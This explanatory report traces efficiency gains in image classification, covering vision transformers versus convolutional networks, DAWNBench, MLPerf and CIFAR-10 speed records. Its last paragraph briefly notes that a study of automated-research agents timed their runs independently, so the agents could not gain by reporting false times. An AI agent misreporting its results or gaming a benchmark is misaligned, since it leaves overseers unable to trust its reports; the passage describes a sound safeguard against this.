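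In all four pairs, the ResNet is more accurate on ImageNet, and the transformer compensates with higher accuracy on other datasets, especially the flowers dataset. On ImageNet alone, the transformer's compute saving is closer to twofold. ViT-B/32 and ResNet-101x1 both reached 80.7%, with the transformer using 1.7 times less compute. After 14 epochs of training, ViT-L/16 reached 87.1% with 2.1 times less compute than ResNet-200x3 needed to reach 87.2%.

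This comparison holds the pre-training data, image size, optimiser and batch size constant. The optimiser, Adam, is unusual for ResNets, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it did slightly better than SGD on average. On ImageNet it did worse for ResNet-50, with 77.5% against SGD's 78.2%. The comparison's main weakness is that its ResNets followed the 2015 design, apart from modified normalisation.

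Some larger savings in the same paper come from less controlled comparisons. ViT-L/16 reached 87.8% on ImageNet after 680 core-days of pre-training on Google's TPUv3 chips, while BiT-L, a large ResNet, took 9,900 core-days to reach 87.5%. ViT-H/14 reached 88.55% in 2,500 core-days, against 12,300 for Noisy Student, an EfficientNet with about the same accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that training schedule, optimiser and weight decay may affect these figures as well as architecture.

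The hybrids did best at small budgets, when there was less compute for learning how images are structured. One reached 84.9% on ImageNet with 106 × 10¹⁸ operations, while ViT-L/32 used 196 × 10¹⁸ to reach 84.4%. The advantage of convolution disappeared at larger budgets.

### What happens with less data

ResNets beat the transformers when Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet-1k alone, reversing the ranking. ViT-L/16 reached 76.5% accuracy, less than the much smaller ViT-B/16 at 77.9%. ViT-L/16 led ViT-B/16 by 1.2 points with pre-training on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection of 14 million images, and by 3.0 points with JFT-300M.

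"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" also reports results for models pre-trained on random subsets of JFT. With 9 million images, ViT-B/32 did much worse than ResNet-50, which takes about the same time to run. With 90 million or more, ViT-B/32 did better. A transformer has to learn from examples patterns similar to the assumptions about images that are built into a convolutional network.

An informal experiment at a far smaller scale had a similar result. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy re-created a 1989 convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. The network had 9,760 weights and trained on 7,291 greyscale images, each 16 pixels wide. Newer training methods cut its test errors from 82 to 32 out of 2,007, but needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23. Karpathy also tried a vision transformer with about as many weights and operations, but could not get it to match the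 convolutional network. He did not report its accuracy or how thoroughly he tuned it, so the result is only suggestive.

### DeiT: a better recipe for ImageNet alone

The poor results on ImageNet-1k were largely due to the training method. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained the same network as ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k with stronger data augmentation and other changes to the training recipe. Both versions were trained for 300 epochs and then fine-tuned on 384-pixel images. The original reached 77.9% accuracy, while the new version, DeiT-B, reached 83.1%. Before fine-tuning, DeiT-B reached 81.8% after 53 hours of training on eight GPUs.

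That run took about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, again counting a multiply-add as two. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' comparison, the transformer run on JFT that used the least compute took 5.5 × 10¹⁹ operations and led to 80.7% accuracy. Extra images therefore did not clearly save compute at this level of accuracy. JFT helped at higher accuracies, which the larger transformers could not reach on ImageNet-1k with the original training recipe.

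Touvron and colleagues raised accuracy further, to as much as 85.2%, with distillation, in which a network learns partly from another network's predictions. They added a second special token whose output had to match the teacher's first guess, and gave the true label and the teacher's guess equal weight in the loss:

loss = ½ × (error against the true label) + ½ × (error against the teacher's guess)

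In distillation, a convolutional teacher worked better than a transformer. The DeiT-B student reached 82.7% accuracy with a convolutional teacher that scored 80.0%, compared with 81.9% when the teacher was another DeiT-B that scored 81.8%. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably picked up some of the assumptions about images that are built into convolutional networks.

Distillation complicates a compute comparison because the teacher also takes compute. The standard teacher uses about 16 billion multiply-adds per image, and the student uses 53 billion for its forward and backward passes, so running the teacher on each altered image adds 30%. Training the teacher takes additional compute.

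### Plain transformers from scratch

Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022) later showed in *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* that the recipe could be much simpler. They trained ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer that uses about as many operations per image as ResNet-50, with light RandAugment and mixup. They reduced the batch size from 4,096 to 1,024, replaced the learned position embeddings with fixed ones, and averaged the patch outputs instead of using the class token. They left out dropout, stochastic depth, CutMix and distillation.

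With 90 epochs of training, these changes raised accuracy from 66.8% to 76.5%. The run took six and a half hours on an eight-core TPU. Extending training to 300 epochs raised accuracy to 80.0% with the new setup, but only to 67.1% with the original. Adding only RandAugment and mixup to the original setup gave 76.1% after 300 epochs, so the remaining changes cut the training compute needed for that accuracy by a factor of at least 3.3.

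The table compares several networks that use similar numbers of operations per image and were trained only on ImageNet-1k. It includes ResNet-50 results from the training recipes covered earlier. Relative compute is calculated from epochs and operations per image.

| Network and recipe | Epochs | Top-1 accuracy | Training compute relative to ResNet-50 with PyTorch's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 90 | 76.1% | 1 |
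| ViT-S/16, original | 90 | 66.8% | 1.1 |
| ViT-S/16, Beyer and colleagues | 90 | 76.5% | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50, A3 | 100 | 78.1% | 0.57 |
| ViT-S/16, Beyer and colleagues | 150 | 78.5% | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50, A2 | 300 | 79.8% | 3.3 |
| ViT-S/16, DeiT | 300 | 79.8% | 3.7 |
| ViT-S/16, Beyer and colleagues | 300 | 80.0% | 3.7 |

With 300-epoch recipes, ResNet-50 (2015) and the 2020 transformer are about level. With the shorter A3 recipe, ResNet-50 is ahead, reaching about 78% with less than a third of the transformer's compute. But A3 was tuned for ResNet-50 and used smaller training images, so a similarly short recipe tuned for transformers might narrow the gap. Beyer and colleagues' results are also slightly conservative, because they held back 1% of the training images to choose settings without using the validation set.

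Larger transformers are even more sensitive to the training recipe. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) compares published recipes for the same networks on 224-pixel ImageNet-1k images. After 300 epochs, ViT-L reached 74.0% accuracy with one recipe and 83.0% with another, while ViT-B ranged from 78.7% to 82.3%. Erdil and Besiroglu's data also include vision transformers, so these differences can add noise to their estimate. The choice of optimiser also matters, as AlgoPerf's transformer task showed.

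### The cost of AlexNet-level accuracy

None of these studies reports when a transformer first passes 79.1% top-5 accuracy, but the cost of a single epoch makes a record unlikely. One epoch of ViT-S/16 on ImageNet-1k takes

4.6 × 10⁹ × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 3 = 1.8 × 10¹⁶ multiply-adds,

three times as much as EfficientNet-b0's entire run in Hernandez and Brown's table. ViT-S/16 would have to reach the target within 15 epochs to use less compute than AlexNet, and within six to use less than ResNet-50. Even the tiny version of DeiT, at 1.3 billion multiply-adds per image, would have to get there in a single epoch to beat EfficientNet-b0.

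Transformer recipes are also poorly suited to fast early progress. The warm-up in Beyer and colleagues' recipe lasted 10,000 updates, or about eight epochs. A shorter warm-up, larger patches or smaller images would reduce the compute needed, so a transformer designed for this target might do better than these figures. But Dai and colleagues found that convolutional layers learn faster early on.

### ConvNeXt: updating a ResNet

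Comparing a 2015 ResNet with a 2020 transformer mixes the effect of attention with five years of other design changes. Liu and colleagues separated the two by changing a ResNet-50 step by step, without adding attention, until it resembled Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and reduces its grid size in stages. Every network after the first row of the table used the same 300-epoch recipe on ImageNet-1k, and all of their accuracies except Swin-T's are averages of three runs.

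| Change, added to all those above it | Top-1 accuracy | Multiply-adds per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original 90-epoch recipe | 76.1% | 4.1 |
| 300-epoch transformer-style recipe | 78.8% | 4.1 |
| More blocks in the third stage | 79.4% | 4.5 |
| Non-overlapping 4 × 4 patches at the input | 79.5% | 4.4 |
| Depthwise convolutions | 78.3% | 2.4 |
| More channels (from 64 to 96 in the first stage) | 80.5% | 5.3 |
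| Inverted blocks, narrow at the ends | 80.6% | 4.6 |
| Depthwise layer at the start of each block | 79.9% | 4.1 |
| 7 × 7 depthwise filters instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% | 4.2 |
| One activation function per block | 81.3% | 4.2 |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4% | 4.2 |
| Layer instead of batch normalisation | 81.5% | 4.5 |
| Separate layers for reducing the grid size | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.3% | 4.5 |

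The final network, ConvNeXt-T, beat Swin-T with the same number of operations. The design changes raised accuracy by 3.2 points and required about 10% more operations than ResNet-50. Part of that gain came from a small change, keeping only one activation function (the step that, in older networks, sets negative values to zero) in each block. A larger version built from ResNet-200 scored 83.6%, against 83.5% for its Swin counterpart.

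Liu and colleagues took Swin's accuracy from earlier work. The training recipes were similar, but the comparison does not show how much either design would have gained from more tuning.

"A ConvNet for the 2020s" also tests a version of ConvNeXt that keeps the same grid size throughout, as a plain ViT does. At three sizes, it reached 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6% accuracy. The matching ViTs reached 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6%, using 3% to 7% more operations per image. At the largest size, however, ConvNeXt trained for 300 epochs and ViT-L for 200, so ConvNeXt used about 45% more training compute to reach the same accuracy.

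Speed again depended on more than the number of operations. On an Nvidia V100, DeiT-S classified 979 images a second and ConvNeXt-T classified 775, although they need almost the same number of operations. ConvNeXt-T was only 2% faster than Swin-T on that GPU but 47% faster on the newer A100.

### CoAtNet: convolution first, attention later

Dai and colleagues asked where in a network convolution and attention each work best. They built five networks of similar size and computational cost. Four of these had four main stages, started with convolution and switched to attention at different points. The fifth was a ViT with a modified form of attention. They trained each network on ImageNet-1k for 300 epochs and on JFT for 3, without data augmentation or other protection against memorisation.

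On ImageNet-1k, networks with more convolutional stages had a smaller gap between training and validation performance, and the ViT did much worse than the rest. On JFT, the all-convolutional network came last. The best two networks there were one with two convolutional stages followed by two attention stages and one with a single convolutional stage. The first did better when fine-tuned on ImageNet, so Dai and colleagues based CoAtNet on it.

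Trained on ImageNet-1k alone, CoAtNet reached 86.0% accuracy with 203 billion multiply-adds per image. NFNet-F5, a purely convolutional network, needed 290 billion for the same accuracy. After pre-training on about 13 million images from ImageNet-21k, CoAtNet reached 88.56%, matching ViT-H/14, which was pre-trained on 23 times as many images.

With JFT-300M pre-training, CoAtNet-3 reached 88.5% accuracy after 580 TPUv3 core-days, under a quarter of the time ViT-H/14 had taken to reach the same accuracy. Another NFNet, a convolutional network pre-trained on the same dataset, reached 89.2% in 1,860 core-days, so it also exceeded ViT-H/14's accuracy in less time. However, the training recipes differed, and core-days depend on how well each design suits TPUs as well as how much arithmetic it needs. The two newer designs also benefited from another year of research.

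### NFNets at very large scale

By 2023 many researchers believed that convolutional networks could not compete with transformers on very large datasets. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) argued that the evidence for this was weak because many papers compared new transformers with the original ResNet.

"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" (2023) tested NFNets, which do without batch normalisation, on JFT-4B, a dataset of about 4 billion labelled images. Pre-training budgets ranged from 400 to 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours. The networks varied in depth and width and trained for between 0.25 and 8 epochs, with the learning rate tuned for each training length. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the best loss fell in a straight line as compute increased, as it does for language models.

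After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, the largest NFNet reached 90.3% accuracy, or 90.4% when each batch included several altered copies of each image. Smith and colleagues measured the training speed of published transformers on the same kind of chip to compare their training compute with the NFNet's.

| Network | Type | Pre-training data | Estimated TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
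| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | JFT-4B | 110,000 | 90.3–90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | JFT-3B | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | JFT-3B | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | JFT-3B | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The differences between the first three are too small to establish a winner. Smith and colleagues estimated the NFNets' training times by eye from typical speeds, and they had optimised the networks for the TPU-v4, so NFNets do less well on other chips. The NFNets also trained on a somewhat larger version of JFT, and the fine-tuning recipes may not have been equally strong. Still, the results are good evidence that convolutional networks keep improving at this scale. The twofold to fourfold advantage of vision transformers in the 2020 study was probably due in large part to the ResNets it used.

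JFT is private, so no one outside Google can repeat these runs or test how far the results depend on its images and labels. The accuracies of around 90% are also a poor measure of algorithmic progress on ImageNet-1k, because the networks learned from billions of additional labelled images.

### The efficiency frontier in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers have tried to make transformers more efficient by approximating attention, restricting it to nearby patches or discarding uninformative patches. *Which Transformer to Favor* (Nauen, Palacio and colleagues, 2023; updated 2025) benchmarks the speed and memory use of more than 45 models on the same hardware. Every model followed the same training recipe, with 90 epochs on ImageNet-21k and then 50 on ImageNet-1k.

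Plain ViTs were on the efficiency frontier for three of the four measures: fine-tuning time, memory use during training, and speed after training. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more accurate and more efficient by that measure. Hybrids of convolution and attention did better on the fourth measure, memory use after training. Some models that discard or merge patches also reached the frontier for speed. TokenLearner was the fastest to fine-tune, though it reached only 77.35% accuracy.

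With 224-pixel images, the pairwise comparisons in attention use so little of the compute that approximating them saves little. Nauen and colleagues found that enlarging the model was usually a better use of compute than enlarging the images. The best models with 384-pixel images were two to four times slower than equally accurate models with smaller images.

Using the same training recipe for every model removes a major source of error, but the recipe may suit some designs better than others. It came from research on plain ViTs, and a few models did worse with it than in their original papers. The only conventional convolutional baseline was ResNet-50, so the benchmark cannot show whether plain ViTs are more efficient than ConvNeXt.

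Kong and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes both, along with newer designs that process patches as a sequence and keep a running summary of it. These models trained on ImageNet-1k and need between 4.4 and 5.3 billion multiply-adds per image:

| Network | Main method of mixing information | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Attention across the whole image | 4.6 | 79.8% |
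| Swin-T | Attention within windows | 4.5 | 81.3% |
| Vittt-S (Kong and colleagues) | Running summary | 5.3 | 81.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | 4.5 | 82.1% |
| MambaVision-T | Running summary and attention | 4.4 | 82.3% |
| VMamba-T | Running summary | 4.9 | 82.5% |

ConvNeXt-T, from 2022, is 0.4 points behind the best network in this group, which needs about 9% more operations. The table matches networks by operations per image, so their total training compute may differ. The plain transformer's result also dates from 2020. At the next size up, Kong and colleagues report 82.7% for their network and 81.8% for DeiT-B. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* had already reported 82.7% for ViT-B in 2022, using a 400-epoch training recipe and a small change that rescales each layer's output.

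Plain transformers have also kept improving. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% accuracy on 384-pixel images for an updated design trained only on ImageNet-1k, using a slightly modified version of an existing recipe. It lists 85.4% for the best earlier ViT and 85.5% for the best convolutional network. NFNet-F5 had already reached 86.0% in 2021, but with 544-pixel images.

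## Speed and cost contests: DAWNBench, MLPerf and CIFAR-10 records

Laboratories pay for machine time rather than operations, and several public contests have measured that time directly. In DAWNBench, a Stanford contest, the listed time to train an ImageNet classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy fell from more than 13 days in October 2017 to 2 minutes and 38 seconds in March 2020. This was a roughly 7,350-fold reduction in under two and a half years, whereas the operations needed to reach AlexNet-level accuracy fell 44-fold over seven years. Most of the difference comes from factors that an operation count leaves out.

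### What time to accuracy measures

Time to accuracy is the wall-clock time that a complete system needs to train a network to a set accuracy on images held out from training. In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) preferred it to simpler measures such as images processed per second because low-precision arithmetic and large batches speed up each epoch, but the network may then need more epochs or never reach the target.

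The measure breaks down roughly as

time = training compute / (number of chips × operations per second each chip achieves)

Better algorithms shorten training by reducing the compute it takes. A contestant can also shorten training without reducing compute, by renting more chips, waiting for faster ones, or writing code that keeps them busier. Cost equals training time multiplied by the number of machines and their hourly price, so it also changes when cloud companies change their prices.

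Software matters a lot because chips usually run far below their advertised speed. Nvidia's V100, the GPU behind many contest entries, can reach 125 trillion operations per second on its Tensor Cores, which are circuits for low-precision matrix arithmetic. Coleman and colleagues profiled one leading DAWNBench entry and found it spent about 85% of its time on steps that did not use those circuits. Batch normalisation and setting negative values to zero took up much of the time. They involve little arithmetic but are slow because the chip has to fetch and store so many numbers.

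### DAWNBench

DAWNBench let contestants change almost anything, including the network, the training recipe and the hardware. The main contest ended in April 2018, but the organisers went on accepting entries for another two years. Stanford DAWN, the research project behind the contest, lists 27 ImageNet training entries, including these:

| Date | Entrant and network | Hardware | Time | Listed cost |
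|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2017 | Stanford, ResNet-152 | 4 M60 GPUs | 13 days 10 h 42 min | $2,323.39 |
| Oct 2017 | Stanford, ResNet-152 | 8 K80 GPUs | 10 days 4 h | $1,112.64 |
| Jan 2018 | DIUx, ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 14 h 38 min | $358.22 |
| Apr 2018 | fast.ai, ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 2 h 57 min | $72.40 |
| Sep 2018 | fast.ai and DIUx, ResNet-50 | 128 V100 GPUs | 18 min 6 s | $118.07 |
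| Sep 2018 | Google, ResNet-50 | 1 Cloud TPU | 2 h 45 min | $12.60 |
| Feb 2019 | GE Healthcare, ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 1 h 45 min | $42.66 |
| Mar 2020 | Alibaba, ResNet-50 | 1 cloud machine | 21 min 38 s | $7.43 |
| Mar 2020 | Alibaba, ResNet-50 | 16 cloud machines | 2 min 38 s | $14.42 |

The two headline ratios use the first row as their baseline:

time: 1,161,697 seconds / 158 seconds = 7,353

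cost: $2,323.39 / $7.43 = 313

The time and cost gains came from different runs. The fastest entry cost $14.42, and the cheapest took almost 22 minutes. Alibaba's 16 machines finished 8.2 times as fast as one machine but used nearly twice as much machine time, so the run cost about twice as much. The gains shrink to about 5,560-fold for time and 150-fold for cost if Stanford's other October 2017 run is the baseline.

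Both baselines were also slow for their time. They used ResNet-152, which needs 2.8 times as many operations per image as ResNet-50, a network from the same 2015 paper that can also reach the target. Four months earlier, a team at Facebook had trained ResNet-50 to similar accuracy in an hour on 256 GPUs. The best time fell only 23-fold between that run and March 2020.

Entries on the same type of machine better show the gains made without new chips. On Amazon's p3.16xlarge, which has eight V100s, training time fell from 14 h 38 min in January 2018 to 2 h 57 min in April and 1 h 45 min in February 2019, an 8.4-fold gain in 13 months. This gain still combines changes to the training recipe with better use of the GPUs, and the first entry was an early attempt on a new machine, so the rate is a poor guide to the long-run trend.

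Between March and September 2018, the training time of Google's entries on a single Cloud TPU fell 4.5-fold, from 12 h 27 min to 2 h 45 min. The cost fell even more, 6.5-fold, from $82.07 to $12.60, because the implied hourly price also dropped, from about $6.60 to $4.60.

Hernandez and Brown cite the $12.60 entry as evidence of falling training costs but date it to September 2017. Stanford DAWN's date of September 2018 must be right, because the contest did not exist in September 2017 and the run used a later version of the TensorFlow software than Google's spring 2018 entries did.

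### fast.ai's recipe

The April 2018 entry came from fast.ai, a small non-profit research lab, and some of its part-time students, who had ten days to prepare. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) describes the main idea, progressive resizing, in which the network trains first on 128-pixel images, then on larger ones, and finishes at 288 pixels. Small images are enough to learn what dogs generally look like, but telling 120 breeds apart takes more detail. Processing a 128-pixel image takes about a third as many operations as processing a 224-pixel one.

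The lab had first tried super-convergence, an unusual schedule in which the learning rate climbs slowly to a very high value while momentum falls, and then the rate comes down again. This worked well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the high rates kept the network from reaching 93% accuracy. Half-precision arithmetic, which lets a V100 use its Tensor Cores, also made the run faster without changing the number of operations.

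In August the lab worked with DIUx, a US Defense Department technology unit, to spread training over 16 machines. Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, lists several further changes. Leaving the batch-normalisation layers out of weight decay saved a couple of epochs. Larger batches in the middle of training made better use of GPU memory. The team also tested the network on whole rectangular photographs instead of square central patches, which cut the time to reach 93% accuracy by 23% without improving the network itself.

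The savings in operations can be estimated from a later run. In Lambda's *Reproduce Fast.ai/DIUx imagenet18 with a Titan RTX server*, the recipe reached 93.0% after 28 epochs. The first 15 epochs were short, the next 11 took on average about 2.7 times as long, and the last two about 5.5 times as long. If those groups used 128-, 224- and 288-pixel images, the run needed as many operations as

15 × (128/224)² + 11 + 2 × (288/224)² = 19.2

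ordinary epochs. That is 4.7 times fewer than the standard 90-epoch recipe for ResNet-50. It is a real algorithmic gain on an unchanged 2015 network, apart from the part that comes from testing on rectangular images.

The recipe was also fast early in training. Lambda's run passed AlexNet-level accuracy by its 14th epoch, after the equivalent of fewer than five ordinary epochs. ResNet-50 took eight in Hernandez and Brown's experiment. Their 44-fold figure would probably have been larger if they had let image size vary.

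Howard put the cost of the 18-minute run at around $40, but Stanford DAWN lists $118.07. The contest priced every entry at Amazon's standard on-demand rate, while the lab rented spot instances, spare machines that Amazon sells at a discount of around 70%. That discount would bring $118 down to about $35, not counting setup time. The April run has the same gap, with $25 advertised and $72.40 listed. Both figures are reasonable, but a cost trend that mixes them would be off by a factor of three.

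Progressive resizing also made training less reliable. Coleman and colleagues reran each of fast.ai's entries five times. The one-machine version reached 93% accuracy in four runs and the four-machine version in three, while the eight- and 16-machine versions succeeded every time. On 2,864 new photographs from Flickr, the fast.ai networks scored 91.3% to 91.9% top-5 accuracy, slightly below the 92.2% of PyTorch's standard ResNet-50, so the fast recipes may have slightly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar images.

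### Large batches and more chips

Training on many GPUs usually means splitting each batch among them. Each GPU calculates gradients for its share of the images, and the system averages the gradients before updating the weights. Each GPU needs enough images to run efficiently, so adding GPUs means enlarging the batch. For a fixed number of epochs, larger batches mean fewer weight updates. Training on ImageNet-1k for 90 epochs takes about 450,000 updates with 256 images per batch and about 14,000 with 8,192.

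Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, made this work with a simple rule: when the batch grows k-fold, multiply the learning rate by k. Suppose k small batches have average gradients g₁ to gₖ. Taking k steps at rate r changes the weights by

−r × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

and one step at rate R on all the images together changes them by

−R × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

The two are equal if R = kr and the gradients barely change over the k small steps. The second condition fails at the start of training, when the weights are changing quickly. Goyal and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs, from 0.1 to 3.2 for a batch of 8,192.

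With this warm-up, the large-batch ResNet-50 had a top-1 error of 23.74%, compared with 23.60% for a batch of 256. Without it, the error was 24.84%. Training time fell from 29 hours on 8 GPUs to one hour on 256 GPUs. Both runs lasted 90 epochs and used the same number of operations, so there was no gain in algorithmic efficiency. Total GPU time rose from 232 to 256 hours because the GPUs had to exchange gradients.

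Error began to climb once batches exceeded about 8,000 images. You, Gitman and Ginsburg (2017), in *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks*, traced part of the problem to using one learning rate for every layer. Early in training a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, they compared the size of each layer's weights with the size of its gradient. The ratio was 5.8 in the first convolutional layer and 1,345 in the first fully connected layer. A step that suits the second could therefore wreck the first. Their method, layer-wise adaptive rate scaling (LARS), gives each layer its own rate:

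layer's rate = γ × η × ‖w‖ / (‖g‖ + β‖w‖)

Here ‖w‖ and ‖g‖ are the overall sizes of the layer's weights and gradient, β is the weight decay, γ is a rate shared by all layers and η is a small constant. Each update then changes every layer's weights by a similar fraction. With a batch of 8,192, LARS raised the original AlexNet's top-1 accuracy from 44.8% to 58.2%, close to the 58.7% AlexNet reached with a batch of 512. ResNet-50 lost only 0.7 points of accuracy at a batch of about 32,000.

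Very large batches still require extra operations. At that size, Yang You and colleagues needed 200 epochs instead of 100 to bring the normalised AlexNet within 0.3 points of its small-batch accuracy. Once a batch is large enough to give an accurate gradient, adding more images provides little information. A laboratory may accept the extra operations to finish training sooner, so a speed record can be a step backwards in algorithmic efficiency.

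### MLPerf

DAWNBench let entrants choose both their hardware and their training method, so it was hard to tell which of the two made an entry fast. MLPerf, which a group of companies and universities launched in 2018, fixed more of the training process so that buyers could compare systems. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, v0.5, which required ResNet-50 to reach 74.9% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Later rounds raised the target to 75.9%.

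Most contestants entered the Closed division, which required the same network and optimiser as a reference program. An Open division allowed any method that reached the target. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, from the consortium that runs MLPerf, the organisers also adjusted the times of runs that reached the target in fewer epochs than the reference. Suppose the reference needs 40 epochs and an entry gets there in 35, taking 7 minutes. Its score becomes

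7 × 40 / 35 = 8 minutes

This stops contestants from winning through a lucky random seed, but it cancels real reductions in training epochs too. Because the network is also fixed, Closed scores can reflect little algorithmic progress.

In the second round of MLPerf, v0.6, Google trained ResNet-50 in 76.9 seconds on 1,024 TPU-v3 chips, using LARS and 72.8 epochs (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019, *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods*). A slightly different form of momentum, retuned for the task, cut this to 64 epochs and 67.1 seconds, with 12% fewer operations. The Closed division did not allow tuning momentum, so the official time stayed at 76.9 seconds.

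The organisers could still admit algorithms by changing the rules. In that round, they had approved LARS for ResNet-50 so that larger systems could compete.

These results span the life of the ResNet-50 test:

| Round | System | Time to target |
|---|---|---|
| v0.5 (December 2018) | 8 V100 GPUs | about 136 minutes |
| v0.5 (December 2018) | 640 V100 GPUs | about 6.3 minutes |
| v0.6 (July 2019) | 1,024 TPU v3 chips | 76.9 seconds |
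| v4.0 (June 2024) | 8 H100 GPUs | 13.4 minutes |
| v4.0 (June 2024) | 3,584 H100 GPUs | 0.2 minutes |

The v0.5 times are calculated from Coleman and colleagues' analysis, in which the 640-GPU system took 82 epochs of 4.6 seconds each and was 21.6 times as fast as a single eight-GPU machine. The v4.0 figures come from Lenovo's *Elevating AI Performance* for eight GPUs and from the hardware news site Wccftech for Nvidia's largest system.

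In MLPerf v0.5, a system with 80 times as many GPUs as another finished training 21.6 times as fast. It processed images only 28 times as fast, partly because its GPUs spent 65% of each epoch communicating. Its larger batches also raised the number of epochs from 63 to 82, so it performed 30% more operations. In v4.0, the largest system had 448 times as many GPUs as Lenovo's and was about 67 times as fast.

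The two eight-GPU results come closest to a matched comparison across rounds. Training became about ten times as fast in five and a half years, even though the accuracy target rose by a point. The H100 is two generations newer than the V100. An Nvidia director told VentureBeat that a new generation typically brings a gain of 2 to 2.5 times, so two generations would bring a gain of 4 to 6.25 times. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.5 for better software and permitted changes to the training settings. This suggests that chips accounted for more of the gain than software did, but the split is rough because it relies on a vendor's rule of thumb rather than a measurement with ResNet-50.

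### The end of the ImageNet test

ResNet-50 probably last appeared in v4.0, in June 2024. Wccftech's list of the seven v4.1 tests does not include image classification, and MLCommons' 2024 results page lists v4.0 as the latest version available for ResNet-50. A later edition of that page, *MLPerf Training*, lists v4.1 instead.

Neither results page gives a reason for dropping it. One likely reason is that the field had shifted toward language models and image generators, which make up most of MLPerf's recent additions. MLPerf regularly replaces old tests with ones closer to current practice. The test had also become awkward to run at large scale. Kumar and colleagues already complained in 2019 that the rules made big systems switch between training and evaluation every few seconds, and by 2024 the whole run lasted about 12 seconds.

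Object detection, in which a network finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each, stayed in MLPerf longer than classification. In June 2025, v5.0 still included a test with a network called RetinaNet. MLCommons reported that 64-processor systems ran this test 1.43 times as fast as in v3.1, while an image-generation test had become 3.68 times as fast. MLCommons took the difference as a sign that companies were putting their effort into newer tasks. NVIDIA still listed computer vision, alongside image generation, among the seven tests of v5.1 that November. In June 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced v6.0, which added two language models and no vision task. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet remains one of AlgoPerf's tasks.

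### CIFAR-10 records

The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 are only 32 pixels wide, so a training run can take seconds. DAWNBench had a CIFAR-10 contest with a target of 94% accuracy, and enthusiasts kept lowering the record time after it ended. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) converts the earlier records to time on one Nvidia A100. DAWNBench's final winner would have taken about 32 seconds, and a 2019 recipe about 10.4 seconds. The best recipe of 2023 took 6.3 seconds.

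Jordan also counted operations, which is rare for speed records. The 3.29-second run takes 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, about a thousandth of the compute used to train AlexNet. A later version of the recipe reportedly takes 2.59 seconds.

Jordan started with a small convolutional network and a conventional recipe, then added one change at a time:

| Change, added to all those above it | Epochs to 94% | Time on one A100 (seconds) |
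|---|---|---|
| Conventional recipe | 45 | 18.3 |
| Whitening filters in the first layer | 21 | 8.0 |
| Later layers start by copying their input | 18 | 6.8 |
| Higher learning rate for normalisation biases | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Lookahead optimiser | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| Averaging predictions over six versions of each test image | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Alternating mirror images | 9.9 | 3.83 |
| Compiling the code | 9.9 | 3.29 |

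The biggest reduction in training comes from whitening filters in the first layer, which alone more than halved the number of epochs needed. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so much of the input is redundant. The filters, which Jordan calculated from the training images and then left unchanged, turn each small patch into uncorrelated numbers of equal variance.

Training recipes usually decide at random whether to flip each image horizontally in each epoch, so half the images appear the same way round twice in a row. Jordan removed this redundancy by flipping each image in every other epoch. This also helped on ImageNet when the recipe used only light augmentation.

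The network stayed almost the same, so cutting training from 45 epochs to 9.9 reduced training operations about 4.5-fold. Training time fell 5.6-fold, and most of the additional speedup came from compiling the code, which left the arithmetic unchanged. Averaging over six versions of each test image saved about an epoch of training but increased the computation needed for every prediction. Without this averaging, the network reaches 93.2% accuracy.

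Jordan compares the result with the best CIFAR-10 network of 2011, which used 26 times as many operations to reach 80.5% accuracy. The new network passes 80.5% well before its training run ends, so the efficiency gain at that accuracy is more than 26-fold over 13 years. Because CIFAR-10 is much smaller than ImageNet, this comparison supports the direction of the ImageNet trend but not its speed.

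### AI agents as contestants

Runs this short suit automated research because an AI agent can test an idea within minutes. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, May 2026) used language-model agents to work on a newer version of Jordan's recipe for 96% accuracy. Five specialist agents covered the network design, the optimiser, image augmentation, the loss and regularisation (protection against memorisation). Each could read the results of earlier trials, including failures, before editing the code. A separate program timed the runs, so the agents could not gain by reporting false times, and rejected any recipe whose average accuracy fell below 96%.

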